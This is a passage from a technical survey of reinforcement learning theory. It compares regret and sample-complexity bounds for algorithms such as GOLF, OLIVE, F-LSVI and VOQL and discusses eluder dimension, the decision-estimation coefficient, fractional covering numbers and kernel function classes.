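Sorting the errors from largest to smallest turns this count into a bound on their sum. For $t > d_{\text{BE}}$, the $t$-th largest error is at most $\sqrt{d_{\text{BE}}B/(t-d_{\text{BE}})}$ unless it is already below $1/\sqrt{K}$. The total at one step is then at most $\sqrt{K} + d_{\text{BE}} + 2\sqrt{d_{\text{BE}}BK}$. Adding up the $H$ steps gives the regret bound

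$$\text{Regret}(K) \le \tilde O\Big(H\sqrt{d_{\text{BE}}\,K\log N}\Big).$$

The factor $\log N$ comes from estimation and determines how much error can go undetected in the data. Exploration contributes the factor $d_{\text{BE}}$, which limits how many times a new policy can reveal an error that earlier policies did not. In the problem with one good action, the bound is of order $\sqrt{AK\log A}$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound $\sqrt{AK}$, and almost all of it comes from exploration.

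For linear functions both factors are of order $d$, so GOLF's regret bound is of order $dH\sqrt{K}$. In the same units, LSVI-UCB's bound is of order $d^{3/2}H\sqrt{K}$. With 100 features and $H = 10$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, GOLF's bound stops being vacuous after a million episodes, compared with 100 million for LSVI-UCB.

#### What GOLF requires

GOLF avoids the extra $\sqrt{d}$ because it is optimistic only at the initial state. Its regression targets contain no bonus, so the cover only has to include functions from $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$. However, choosing the most optimistic member of $\mathcal{B}$ requires optimising over all steps at once under constraints that link them, and no efficient method exists for this in general.

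The analysis also needs completeness. An older algorithm, OLIVE, does not, because it averages the Bellman error itself rather than its square and so avoids the double-sampling problem. OLIVE runs the most optimistic policy, estimates the average error of every function on the resulting data, and discards functions whose error is too large. Positive and negative errors can cancel, so each batch rules out fewer functions. OLIVE needs up to $d_{\text{BE}}H+1$ batches of order $H^2d_{\text{BE}}\log N/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while GOLF needs about as many episodes in total as OLIVE uses in one batch. For $d_{\text{BE}} = 100$ and $H = 10$, OLIVE needs up to about 1,000 times as many episodes as GOLF.

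### Why explicit bonuses need a larger cover

Practical algorithms usually add a bonus $b$ to each estimate $f$ instead of searching a confidence set. The cover must then account for the bonuses too, as in LSVI-UCB. Rounding $f$ and $b$ separately gives $N_{\mathcal{V}}(\varepsilon) \le N_{\mathcal{F}}(\varepsilon/2)\,N_{\mathcal{B}}(\varepsilon/2)$, where $N_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the covering number of the resulting value functions and $N_{\mathcal{B}}$ is that of the bonuses.

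For a general class, the natural bonus at $(s,a)$ is the largest difference $f(s,a) - f'(s,a)$ between two functions that both fit the data. This bonus depends on the whole dataset. In a linear class, a $d \times d$ matrix summarises the data, but a general class has no such summary, and each of the $T$ state-action pairs can change the bonus. The bound on $\log N_{\mathcal{B}}$ then grows in proportion to $T$, as does $\beta$, which makes the regret bound vacuous.

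#### Sensitivity sampling

Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, compute the bonus from a small weighted subset of the data. Their algorithm, $\mathcal{F}$-LSVI, otherwise works like LSVI-UCB with regression over $\mathcal{F}$. The sensitivity of a pair $z$ in the dataset $\mathcal{Z}$ is

$$\max_{f,f'}\;\frac{\big(f(z)-f'(z)\big)^2}{\sum_{x\in\mathcal{Z}}\big(f(x)-f'(x)\big)^2},$$

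where the maximum is over pairs of functions whose total squared difference is at least a small constant $\lambda$. It is the largest share of the evidence for telling two functions apart that can come from $z$ alone. In an unrestricted table, a pair that the agent has visited $n$ times has sensitivity $1/n$ at each visit.

The algorithm keeps $z$ with probability $p_z$ proportional to its sensitivity and includes $1/p_z$ copies if it does. On average, this leaves the squared distance between any two functions unchanged. Bernstein's inequality and a union bound over pairs from the cover then show that the subset preserves all these distances up to a constant factor and a small additive error. If only one of a million data points distinguishes two functions, a uniform 1% sample will probably miss it, but sensitivity sampling keeps it because the point's sensitivity is close to 1.

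The subset is small because the sensitivities add up to at most order $\dim_E(\mathcal{F})$, up to logarithmic factors. In the tabular case, they add up to the number of distinct pairs. The general proof sorts the data into bins, as in the pigeonhole lemma. A point that depends on the contents of $j-1$ bins has sensitivity at most $2/j$, and no bin holds more than $\dim_E(\mathcal{F})$ points. Since $p_z$ also contains a factor of order $\log N_{\mathcal{F}}$ for the union bound, the subset has about $\dim_E(\mathcal{F})\log N_{\mathcal{F}}$ distinct pairs.

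The published constants are so large that the subset becomes small relative to the data only in very long runs. For a linear class with 20 features, $H = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the rule keeps roughly 3 million of 10 million pairs and roughly 4 million of 1 billion.

#### Covering the states and actions

A small subset still allows infinitely many bonuses if the state space is infinite, because each remaining pair can be any point in that space. Wang and colleagues therefore also round the pairs to a finite cover of $\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}$. Two pairs are close in this cover if every function in $\mathcal{F}$ gives them nearly equal values. Counting the possible subsets gives

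$$\log N_{\mathcal{B}} \approx \dim_E(\mathcal{F})\cdot\log N_{\mathcal{F}}\cdot\log N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}),$$

up to logarithmic factors. The last factor can be large. If states are greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 levels, simply counting the images bounds it by about 39,000. On a computer, the limited precision of stored numbers already does this rounding.

The bonus also requires a stronger completeness assumption. Because the targets include bonuses and lie outside $\mathcal{F}$, the class must contain the Bellman image of every function from states to $[0,H]$, not only the images of its own members.

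With per-step rewards of up to 1, the resulting regret is of order

$$\dim_E(\mathcal{F})\sqrt{\log N_{\mathcal{F}}\cdot\log N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A})\cdot H^2T}.$$

One factor of $\sqrt{\dim_E(\mathcal{F})}$ comes from exploration and the other from the size of the bonus class. For linear functions, the bound is a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ worse than that of LSVI-UCB, but a sharper analysis of the sampling step removes the difference. For a table with 100 states, 4 actions and $H = 10$, the bound is more than 1,000 times the optimal one. However, each episode requires only regressions and width computations, which are efficient for many function classes.

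### Weighted regression removes the bonus cover from the leading term

Agarwal, Jin and Zhang (2022), in *VOQL*, keep the explicit bonus but remove its cover from the leading term. As in LSVI-UCB++, they weight each observation by an estimate of its variance $\sigma_i^2$ and split the noise in the targets into a part from the fixed function $V^*$ and a remainder with small variance. To measure exploration under such weights, they define a generalized eluder dimension, the largest possible value over all sequences of inputs and weights of

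$$\sum_{i=1}^K\min\left\{1,\;\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\,\sup_{f,f'}\frac{\big(f(z_i)-f'(z_i)\big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{j<i}\big(f(z_j)-f'(z_j)\big)^2/\sigma_j^2}\right\}.$$

This definition adds up how uncertain each new input is, whereas the original counts the inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. If all weights are 1, the sum is at most 1 plus the ordinary eluder dimension at scale $\sqrt{\lambda/K}$. For linear classes, the sum is of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors, for all permitted weights.

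VOQL (Variance-weighted Optimistic Q-Learning) uses two auxiliary estimates, one overly optimistic and one overly pessimistic, to keep the weights valid for later value functions. Both come from unweighted regressions. All later optimistic estimates lie between them, so the gap between the two bounds the remainder. The auxiliary estimates still need the large cover that includes the bonuses, but the main estimate needs only a width of order $\sqrt{\log N}$. If the main optimistic estimate and the overly optimistic one differ too much at some state, the agent follows the overly optimistic one for the rest of the episode, and the analysis shows that this happens rarely.

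The table gives the leading terms of the regret bounds, with rewards scaled so that the total per episode is at most 1. For VOQL, $\dim$ is the generalized eluder dimension.

| Algorithm | General class | Linear, $d$ features |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{F}$-LSVI | $\dim\sqrt{\log N\,\log N(\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A})}\;H\sqrt{K}$ | $d^2H\sqrt{K}$ |
| GOLF | $\sqrt{\dim\,\log N}\;H\sqrt{K}$ | $dH\sqrt{K}$ |
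| VOQL | $\sqrt{\dim\,\log N}\;\sqrt{HK}$ | $d\sqrt{HK}$ |

VOQL improves on GOLF by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ and needs only regressions and a way to compute the bonus, but it has a long initial phase. For general classes, the second term of its bound contains $H^5$ and the square of the log covering number of the state-action space. With the images above and $H = 10$, these two factors alone make the bound vacuous for the first $10^{14}$ episodes. In the linear case, the second term is $d^6H^5$, or $10^{17}$ for 100 features, compared with $10^{21}$ for LSVI-UCB++.

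### Counting only functions close to the truth

The eluder dimension can also be too pessimistic because it accounts for functions that the agent would rule out early. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, show that this matters when the best possible cost is small. Suppose the agent minimises a cost between 0 and 1, and the best action has mean cost $\eta^*$. A first-order bound on the regret after $n$ trials is of order $\sqrt{n\eta^*\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ measures the complexity of the class, so the regret is small when $\eta^*$ is small.

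In a logistic model, the probability of failure is a sigmoid of a linear score between $-S$ and $S$, so it can be as low as about $e^{-S}$, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. Bounds based on the ordinary eluder dimension contain a factor $\kappa \approx e^S$, the inverse of the sigmoid's smallest slope. If $\Gamma$ contains $\kappa$, then $\kappa$ cancels $\eta^*$, and the bound is again of order $\sqrt{n}$. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the ordinary dimension can grow exponentially in $S$, but the exponent in their lower bound is at most $S/4300$. The problem is therefore unavoidable for very large $S$, but the lower bound gives little information about realistic values.

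Their localized dimension uses a function's expected excess loss, which is how much worse the function predicts on average than the true one. An input is independent at scale $\omega$ if some function has a total excess loss of at most $\omega$ on the earlier inputs but more than $\omega$ on the new one. The ordinary dimension allows every scale above $\varepsilon$, and the localized one adds an upper cutoff $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is of order $1/\kappa$, only functions near the true one matter, and the dimension of a logistic class is of order $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, with no factor of $\kappa$.

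Functions far from the true one add a separate term of order $\beta/\sigma$ times the dimension at scale $\sigma$. This term contains $\kappa$ but grows only logarithmically with $n$. For $S = 7$, where the best action fails about once in 1,100 trials, removing $\kappa$ from the leading term reduces it by a factor of about 33. Localization changes only the part of the bound that comes from exploration, because the covering number in $\beta$ does not depend on $\kappa$.

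The cutoff appears only in the analysis, so the agent does not need its value. An earlier method for logistic problems instead began with a warm-up phase of carefully chosen actions. Such a phase is not feasible in problems with many steps, because the agent cannot go directly to an arbitrary state to test it.

For those problems, Bakhtiari and colleagues modify GOLF by replacing the squared loss with another loss, such as the log loss. The squared loss cannot give a first-order bound because it does not penalise errors near zero strongly enough. If $v^*$ is the optimal expected cost of an episode, the leading term of their regret bound is of order

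$$H\sqrt{v^*\,\bar d\,n\log N},$$

where $n$ is now the number of episodes and $\bar d$ is the localized dimension averaged over steps. When the optimal policy has an expected cost of 0.01 per episode, the factor $\sqrt{v^*}$ reduces this term to a tenth of its value at $v^* = 1$. The algorithm still requires completeness and a search over the confidence set, which is no easier to carry out than in GOLF.

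## Whether the logarithm of class size is necessary or sufficient

All the upper bounds so far combine the log covering number with other conditions, such as completeness, data coverage or a small eluder dimension. Conditions beyond class size are needed, because lower bounds show that even a small class can require many samples. Conversely, some classes with no finite cover are easy to learn, because an agent can make good decisions without identifying the true function.

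### Realizability and coverage are not enough

Fitted Q-iteration can succeed with a number of samples proportional to $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ if the class is complete and the data have bounded concentrability. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability could not replace completeness here. Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2021) proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. Their class contains two functions, so $\log|\mathcal{F}| \approx 0.69$, and the concentrability coefficient is a constant, but every algorithm needs at least on the order of $S^{1/3}$ samples to find a good policy, where $S$ is the number of states.

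A small example shows how this can happen. In the first state, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 5/12 and a risky action that leads to one of $m$ intermediate states. Only some of these states are reachable, and the learner does not know which. The process then moves to a final state X, Y or Z, whatever the agent does. X gives a reward of 1 and Z gives 0. The problem has two versions.

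| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Chance of X from a reachable state (otherwise Z) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of Y from an unreachable state (otherwise Z) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Reward at Y | 1 | 1/3 |
| Value of every intermediate state | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The risky action is best in version 1 and the safe one in version 2. The class contains both versions' optimal value functions. Neither function depends on which states are reachable, because all intermediate states have the same value.

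Suppose a fifth of the data comes from each of the two first actions, a fifth from X, a fifth from Z, and a fifth from intermediate states drawn uniformly. No policy can reach Y, so the concentrability coefficient is only 10 even though there are no data from Y. In both versions, the tuples that start in an intermediate state end in X a quarter of the time, in Y a quarter, and in Z half. To tell the versions apart, the learner must see the same intermediate state in two tuples, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ samples. With $m = 10^{12}$ and 100,000 tuples, 20,000 tuples start in an intermediate state and another 20,000 reach one through the risky action. Two of these 40,000 tuples share an intermediate state in only about one dataset in 1,000.

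In either version, fitted Q-iteration returns the function it starts from. If that function assigns 1 to Y, the average target at the intermediate states is $1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2$. If it assigns 1/3, the average target is $1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3$.

The class is not complete, because in version 1 applying the Bellman operator to the wrong function gives 1/2 at reachable states and 1/6 at unreachable ones. To be complete in every case, a class must contain a function for every possible set of reachable states, which raises the logarithm of its size to about $0.69m$. A class of models for this problem is just as large. The lower bound is therefore consistent with the guarantee for model classes, which requires only realizability but has $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ in place of $\log|\mathcal{F}|$.

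The data from unreachable states cause the difficulty. Without those data, the learner would see X after half of the intermediate states in version 1 and after a third in version 2. Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu call this problem over-coverage. They also prove a second lower bound for data gathered by running policies, where every state in the data is reachable. An exploring agent avoids the difficulty in this example because, by Hoeffding's inequality, it needs only about 270 tries of the risky action to learn with 95% confidence whether that action is worth more than the safe one.

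### Exponential lower bounds for linear optimal values

Exploration does not always help, even with a simulator. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2021) shows that when $Q^*$ is linear in $d$ known features, any algorithm guaranteed to find a good policy may need a number of simulator queries exponential in the smaller of $d$ and the horizon $H$. Yet the log covering number is only about 530 for $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with weights and features of length at most 1.

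The construction relies on the fact that $d$-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly orthogonal unit vectors, one of which determines $Q^*$. In a one-step problem with linear rewards, the agent could estimate that vector by trying $d$ independent actions. With many steps, it observes rewards rather than $Q^*$ itself, and in this construction it learns almost nothing from them until it comes across the right direction.

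*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) lists lower bounds of order $2^d$ for linear $Q^*$ in general and order $d$ when the process is deterministic. The class of linear functions is the same in both cases, so its size cannot account for the difference. Algorithms such as LSVI-UCB avoid the exponential bound by assuming that the transitions are also linear in the features.

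### When class size is the right price and when it is too high

For tabular problems, the log covering number is of order $SA$, up to a logarithm. The regret lower bound of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ implies that an average loss of $\varepsilon$ per episode takes at least on the order of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, so the two match in their dependence on $SA$.

The lower bound contains the factor $SA$ only once, but GOLF's regret bound multiplies the log covering number by the Bellman eluder dimension, and both can be of order $SA$. For 100 states and 4 actions, the product overstates the number of episodes needed by a factor of about 400, ignoring logarithms and the horizon. In a linear bandit, a one-step problem with rewards linear in $d$ features, however, both factors are necessary, and the optimal sample complexity is of order $d^2/\varepsilon^2$.

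Other classes are far larger than their difficulty suggests. Suppose an agent has 1,000 actions, of which 500 always pay 1 and the rest always pay 0. The class contains a function for every possible set of 500 good actions, so the logarithm of its size is about 689. An agent that chooses actions at random finds a good one in two tries on average. If only one of the 1,000 actions is good, the class is much smaller, but the agent takes far longer to find that action.

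*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2026) uses an infinite class of the same kind, containing all functions on $[0,1]$ that equal 1 on half of the interval and 0 on the other half. The class has no finite cover at radius 0.4, yet random choice again succeeds after two tries on average. The agent needs only one good action, so it can succeed while learning almost nothing about the function as a whole.

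### The decision-estimation coefficient

Foster and colleagues propose a measure of difficulty that does not count functions. A decision $\pi$ is an action in a one-step problem or a whole policy in reinforcement learning. A model $M$ from a class $\mathcal{M}$ gives the distribution $M(\pi)$ of everything the agent observes after that decision, including the reward. Let $L(M,\pi)$ be the expected loss of $\pi$ compared with the best decision under $M$. For a reference model $\bar M$ and a constant $\lambda > 0$, the decision-estimation coefficient is

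$$\text{dec}_\lambda(\mathcal{M},\bar M) = \min_p\,\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p}\Big[L(M,\pi) - \lambda\,D^2\big(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

where $p$ is a distribution over decisions and $D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance. The reference $\bar M$ is the agent's current guess. The coefficient is small if the agent can choose decisions so that, for every possible true model, it either loses little or obtains data that would expose the guess as wrong.

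In the problem with one good action among $A$, let $M_i$ be the model in which action $i$ is the good one, and let $\bar M$ be a model with no good action. $M_i$ and $\bar M$ differ only at action $i$, where the squared distance is about $\Delta^2$. When $A$ is large, the average over $i$ of the expression in brackets is therefore about $\Delta - \lambda\Delta^2/A$ for any distribution $p$. Choosing $\Delta = A/(2\lambda)$ gives $A/(4\lambda)$. If the agent saw the rewards of all actions after every decision, the coefficient would be of order $1/\lambda$, regardless of $A$.

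#### Where the log of the model class enters

The upper bound comes from an algorithm called Estimation-to-Decisions. Before each of $K$ rounds, it computes an estimate $\hat M_k$ from the data so far and draws its decision from the distribution $p$ that attains the minimum for $\bar M = \hat M_k$. The expected loss in that round is then at most the coefficient plus $\lambda$ times the estimate's expected squared error. Summing over rounds gives

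$$\text{Regret}(K) \le K\max_{\bar M}\,\text{dec}_\lambda(\mathcal{M},\bar M) + \lambda\cdot\text{Est},$$

where $\text{Est}$ is the total squared Hellinger error of the estimates.

The class size enters only through $\text{Est}$. For a finite class, the algorithm can predict with a mixture of all models, weighted by how well they have explained the data. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence of observations is the average of the individual models' probabilities, so it is at least $1/|\mathcal{M}|$ times the true model's. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds the true model's by at most $\log|\mathcal{M}|$, and this excess bounds the squared Hellinger error in expectation. For infinite classes, Foster and colleagues replace $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ with the minimum over $\varepsilon$ of $\log N(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^2K$, where $N(\varepsilon)$ is the number of models in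 a Hellinger cover.

Their lower bound has no such term. Up to logarithmic factors, and with the class restricted to models near the reference, it is

$$\text{Regret}(K) \gtrsim \max_\lambda\,\min\big\{K\cdot\text{dec}_\lambda,\;\lambda\big\}.$$

The proof fixes an algorithm and a reference model and considers the decisions the algorithm makes on average under that reference. By the definition of the coefficient, those decisions perform poorly under some alternative model that generates fairly similar data. The proof compares the reference only with this alternative, so the number of other models doesn't affect the result.

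The two bounds on sample complexity differ by a factor of order $\log|\mathcal{M}|$, and neither is always tight. With $A$ independent actions, the lower bound of $\sqrt{AK}$ is optimal. For a $d$-dimensional linear bandit, the upper bound matches the optimal regret, which is of order $d\sqrt{K}$, while the lower bound is only of order $\sqrt{dK}$.

#### Covering decisions instead of models

Foster and colleagues reduce the gap by covering decisions. A decision cover contains, for every model, some decision with a loss of at most $\varepsilon$. For 1,000 independent actions, covering models gives a regret bound of order $1{,}000\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithms. A decision cover needs only the 1,000 actions, so the logarithm of its size is 6.9 and the bound falls to about $83\sqrt{K}$, compared with an optimal order of $32\sqrt{K}$. The decision-cover bound uses the coefficient of the convex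 hull of $\mathcal{M}$, which contains all mixtures of models and can be harder to learn than $\mathcal{M}$ itself.

The framework also applies to a class of value functions if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every decision process consistent with a function in the class. The lower bounds still hold in this case, but the upper bounds are generally not tight. In the two-function example, the corresponding model class has a log size of about $0.69m$.

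### The fractional covering number

A decision cover can still be very large even when a good action is easy to find. If 500 of 1,000 actions are good but we don't know which, any set of 500 could all be bad, so the smallest cover has 501 actions. Yet an action chosen uniformly at random is good with probability 1/2, whichever 500 are good.

Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, measure this probability directly. Their fractional covering number is

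$$N_{\text{frac}}(\mathcal{M},\Delta) = \min_p\,\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\;\frac{1}{p\big(\{\pi : L(M,\pi)\le\Delta\}\big)}.$$

It is the reciprocal of the probability that a decision drawn from the best single distribution $p$ has a loss of at most $\Delta$ under the least favourable model. It equals 2 for the class with 500 good actions and 1,000 for the class with only one.

The fractional number never exceeds the number of models or the number of decisions, and it can be much smaller. For rewards that are concave functions of $d$ variables, Chen and colleagues report a log covering number exponential in $d$, while $\log N_{\text{frac}}$ is at most of order $d$, up to logarithmic factors. But if the task is to estimate a parameter and the loss is the distance from the true parameter, $N_{\text{frac}}(\Delta)$ lies between the ordinary covering numbers at radii $2\Delta$ and $\Delta$. The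 ordinary log covering number is then the right measure of what the learner has to distinguish.

#### Which bandit problems are learnable

A structured bandit is a one-step problem with a known class of possible reward functions. Chen and colleagues prove that an agent with Gaussian reward noise can learn such a class in a finite number of trials if and only if $N_{\text{frac}}(\Delta)$ is finite for every $\Delta > 0$. If $K^*$ is the number of trials needed for an average loss of $\Delta$, then, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

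$$\log N_{\text{frac}}(2\Delta) \;\lesssim\; K^* \;\lesssim\; \frac{N_{\text{frac}}(\Delta/2)}{\Delta^2}.$$

*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (Hanneke and Wang, 2024) gives the same characterization for arbitrary bounded noise, using the reciprocal of $N_{\text{frac}}$. The upper bound follows from drawing slightly more than $N_{\text{frac}}$ actions from $p$, testing each about $1/\Delta^2$ times and keeping the best.

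Their lower bound has a short proof. Suppose an algorithm finds an action with a loss of at most $\Delta$ in $K$ trials, with probability at least 1/2, for every reward function in the class. If the algorithm receives fair coin flips in place of the 0–1 rewards, then for any true function, the flips match its rewards with probability $2^{-K}$. The algorithm's output therefore has a loss of at most $\Delta$ with probability at least $2^{-K-1}$. The distribution of this output does not depend on the true function, so it can serve as $p$ in the definition, which gives $N_{\text{frac}} \le 2^{K+1}$.

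#### Why the gap is exponential

The two bounds are far apart. With one good action among 1,000 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the lower bound is of order 7 and the upper bound is of order 100,000, which is the correct order. For a linear bandit with $d = 20$ and the same $\Delta$, the upper bound is of order $10^{22}$, while $d^2/\Delta^2$ is 40,000.

No function of $N_{\text{frac}}$ alone can close this gap. Hanneke and Wang construct classes that have the same fractional covering number but whose sample complexity can be anywhere from the logarithm of that number to the number itself, up to logarithmic factors. In each class, one of many candidate actions is good, and extra actions serve as signposts. A signpost on the correct path has a mean reward of 1/3 if the good action is to the left and 2/3 if it is to the right. With about a million candidates and signposts at 20 levels, the agent needs only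 a few tries at each level. Without signposts, it has to search all the candidates. $N_{\text{frac}}$ is about a million in both cases because it does not account for information from bad actions.

### Results that narrow the gap

The decision-estimation coefficient does account for that information, so Chen and colleagues combine the two measures. Let $K_{\text{dec}}(\mathcal{M})$ be the sample complexity that the coefficient implies, without any term for class size. Under regularity conditions and up to logarithmic factors, they prove

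$$\max\big\{K_{\text{dec}}(\mathcal{M}),\;\log N_{\text{frac}}(2\Delta)\big\} \;\lesssim\; K^* \;\lesssim\; K_{\text{dec}}\big(\text{co}(\mathcal{M})\big)\,\log N_{\text{frac}}(\Delta/2),$$

where $\text{co}(\mathcal{M})$ is the convex hull. If $\mathcal{M}$ is convex, the upper bound is at most about the square of the lower one. This covers bandits with independent actions and with linear, concave or smooth rewards. For linear bandits, the product is of order $(d/\Delta^2)\cdot d$, which is optimal.

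Most model classes in reinforcement learning are not convex. If a coin flip before each episode selects one of two Markov decision processes, early transitions can provide evidence about which one was selected. The next state then depends on the history as well as the current state and action, so the mixture is not a Markov decision process over the same states. The convex hull in the upper bound is also necessary in general. Chen and colleagues cite a class of partially observed problems whose sample complexity is not polynomial in $K_{\text{dec}}(\mathcal{M})$ and the logarithm of the number of decisions.

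Chen and Rakhlin (2025), in *Decision Making in Changing Environments*, extend the theory to an adversary that changes the model within a constraint set unknown to the learner. Their upper and lower bounds again differ by a logarithm, here of the number of possible constraint sets, which becomes $\log|\mathcal{M}|$ when the environment is fixed. They also show that under local differential privacy, where the learner sees only randomised versions of the observations, any problem class is learnable exactly when its fractional covering number is finite. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) instead groups models and policies, which lets the learner reduce the estimation term by accepting a larger exploration term.

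Any such characterization depends on noise. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) gives classes that an agent can learn from exact rewards but not if the rewards have any noise. For example, suppose that only action $k$ out of infinitely many gives reward 1, and an extra action gives reward $1/(2k)$. One exact observation of the extra action reveals $k$. With noise, larger values of $k$ are harder to tell apart, and $N_{\text{frac}}$ is infinite. The paper also proves that no combinatorial dimension of finite character, meaning one that finite sets of actions and functions can certify, fully characterizes bandit learnability. The fractional covering number is not such a dimension, because it optimises over probability distributions.

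Hanneke and Wang (2026) study bandits in which an adversary picks a new reward function from the class every round. The agent competes with the best fixed action, which is the one that maximizes the average of the chosen functions. They prove that the class is learnable if and only if the fractional covering number of its convex hull is finite at every $\Delta$ between 0 and 1. The class of functions that equal 1 on half of $[0,1]$ is therefore not learnable in this setting, although it is when the reward function is fixed. Two of these functions can overlap at a single point and average 1/2 everywhere else, so an adversary that alternates between them leaves the agent with one good action among infinitely many.

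Against an adversary that reacts to the agent's choices, their algorithm uses a finite set of distributions over actions. For every function in the convex hull, at least one of these distributions must put high probability on near-optimal actions. Their bound on the size of this set is exponential in the fractional covering number, and they leave open whether the two are more tightly related.

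## Kernel classes: when the covering number grows too fast

For tabular and linear classes, the log covering number grows only logarithmically as the radius $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so using a very fine cover adds little to the regret bound. Kernel classes are richer, and for many of them the log covering number grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. The covering step can then make a regret bound vacuous however many episodes the agent runs. Theorists study kernel classes because they are far more flexible than linear ones but still allow exact calculations, and because very wide neural networks behave like kernel models.

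### Linear functions of infinitely many features

A kernel $k(z,z')$ measures how similar two inputs are. Here the inputs are state-action pairs $z = (s,a)$ in the cube $[0,1]^d$, where $d = d_S + d_A$ is the number of state coordinates plus the number of action coordinates. So $d$ now counts coordinates rather than features. Under mild conditions the kernel has an expansion

$$k(z,z') = \sigma_1\,\phi_1(z)\,\phi_1(z') + \sigma_2\,\phi_2(z)\,\phi_2(z') + \cdots,$$

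with positive eigenvalues $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ and eigenfunctions $\phi_m$. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of $k$ contains the functions

$$f = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} w_m\sqrt{\sigma_m}\,\phi_m \quad\text{with finite norm}\quad \|f\| = \sqrt{\sum_{m} w_m^2}.$$

Functions in a kernel class are linear in the features $\sqrt{\sigma_m}\,\phi_m(z)$. If $k(z,z) \le 1$, as papers usually assume, then $|f(z)| \le \|f\|$ for every $z$. Ridge regression remains practical with infinitely many features because its predictions depend on the features only through kernel values. With $n$ observations, the learner inverts an $n \times n$ matrix.

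The eigenvalues determine how rich the space is. If only finitely many are positive, the class is linear. For the squared exponential kernel, the eigenvalues decay exponentially. For the Matérn kernel with smoothness $\nu$, they decay like $m^{-p}$ with $p = 1 + 2\nu/d$, which is slow when $d$ is large. When $\nu = 1/2$, the Matérn kernel is $k(z,z') = e^{-|z-z'|/\ell}$ for some length $\ell$, and larger values of $\nu$ give smoother functions. The RKHS of a Matérn kernel is a Sobolev space, whose members have, loosely speaking, $\nu + d/2$ square-integrable derivatives.

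The information gain plays the part that the number of features plays in linear models. Let $G$ be the matrix with entries $k(z_i,z_j)$ for $n$ inputs, and let $\lambda$ be the ridge parameter. Then

$$\Gamma(n) = \max_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\;\frac{1}{2}\log\det\big(I + G/\lambda\big).$$

For a linear kernel, the information gain $\Gamma(n)$ is the determinant term in the self-normalized inequality behind LSVI-UCB. For any kernel, $n$ observations barely reduce uncertainty about features with $n\sigma_m$ well below $\lambda$. If $\sigma_m = m^{-p}$, that leaves about $n^{1/p}$ features that the data can help estimate. Matérn kernels have $p = (2\nu+d)/d$, so $\Gamma(n)$ is of order $n^{d/(2\nu+d)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\nu = 2.5$, four state coordinates and two action coordinates, the information gain is of order $n^{6/11}$, or about 1,900 for a million observations.

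### Covers from a truncated expansion

To cover the functions with $\|f\| \le R$, we can keep the first $D$ terms of the expansion and round their weights. Suppose a constant bounds all the eigenfunctions. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the discarded terms add up to at most order

$$R\sqrt{\sum_{m>D}\sigma_m} \;\approx\; R\,D^{-\nu/d}$$

at every input. Keeping this below $\varepsilon/2$ takes $D$ of order $(R/\varepsilon)^{d/\nu}$. The volume argument for linear classes then gives a log covering number of about $D\log(1+4R/\varepsilon)$.

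The exploration bonus is again $\beta\sqrt{\psi(z)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\psi(z)}$, where $\psi(z)$ is now the infinite feature vector. If $\beta \le B$, dropping all features after the first $D$ changes the bonus by at most order $B D^{-\nu/d}$. A cover therefore needs $D$ of order $(B/\varepsilon)^{d/\nu}$, and the remaining matrix has $D^2$ entries. Together, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\log N(\varepsilon) \;\lesssim\; \Big(\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{d/\nu} + \Big(\frac{B}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2d/\nu}.$$

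*Kernelized Reinforcement Learning with Order Optimal Regret Bounds* (Vakili and Olkhovskaya, 2023) proves a bound of this form that also accounts for the side length of the cube.

In a linear class, the number of features is fixed, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ only requires rounding their weights more finely. Here, a smaller $\varepsilon$ also requires more features, which produces the powers of $1/\varepsilon$. In the example, the exponents are 2.4 and 4.8, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first term by about 5 and the second by about 28.

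Known symmetries shrink the cover. Suppose a factory has five identical machines, and relabelling them changes neither the rewards nor the dynamics. The learner can average the kernel over the $5! = 120$ relabellings, which leaves only symmetric functions. At fine resolution, about one eigenfunction in 120 remains, so the first term falls by a factor of roughly 120 and the second by roughly $120^2 = 14{,}400$. The exponents stay the same, because only a continuous symmetry, such as invariance under rotation, lowers the effective dimension that determines them.

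### Kernel value iteration and its regret

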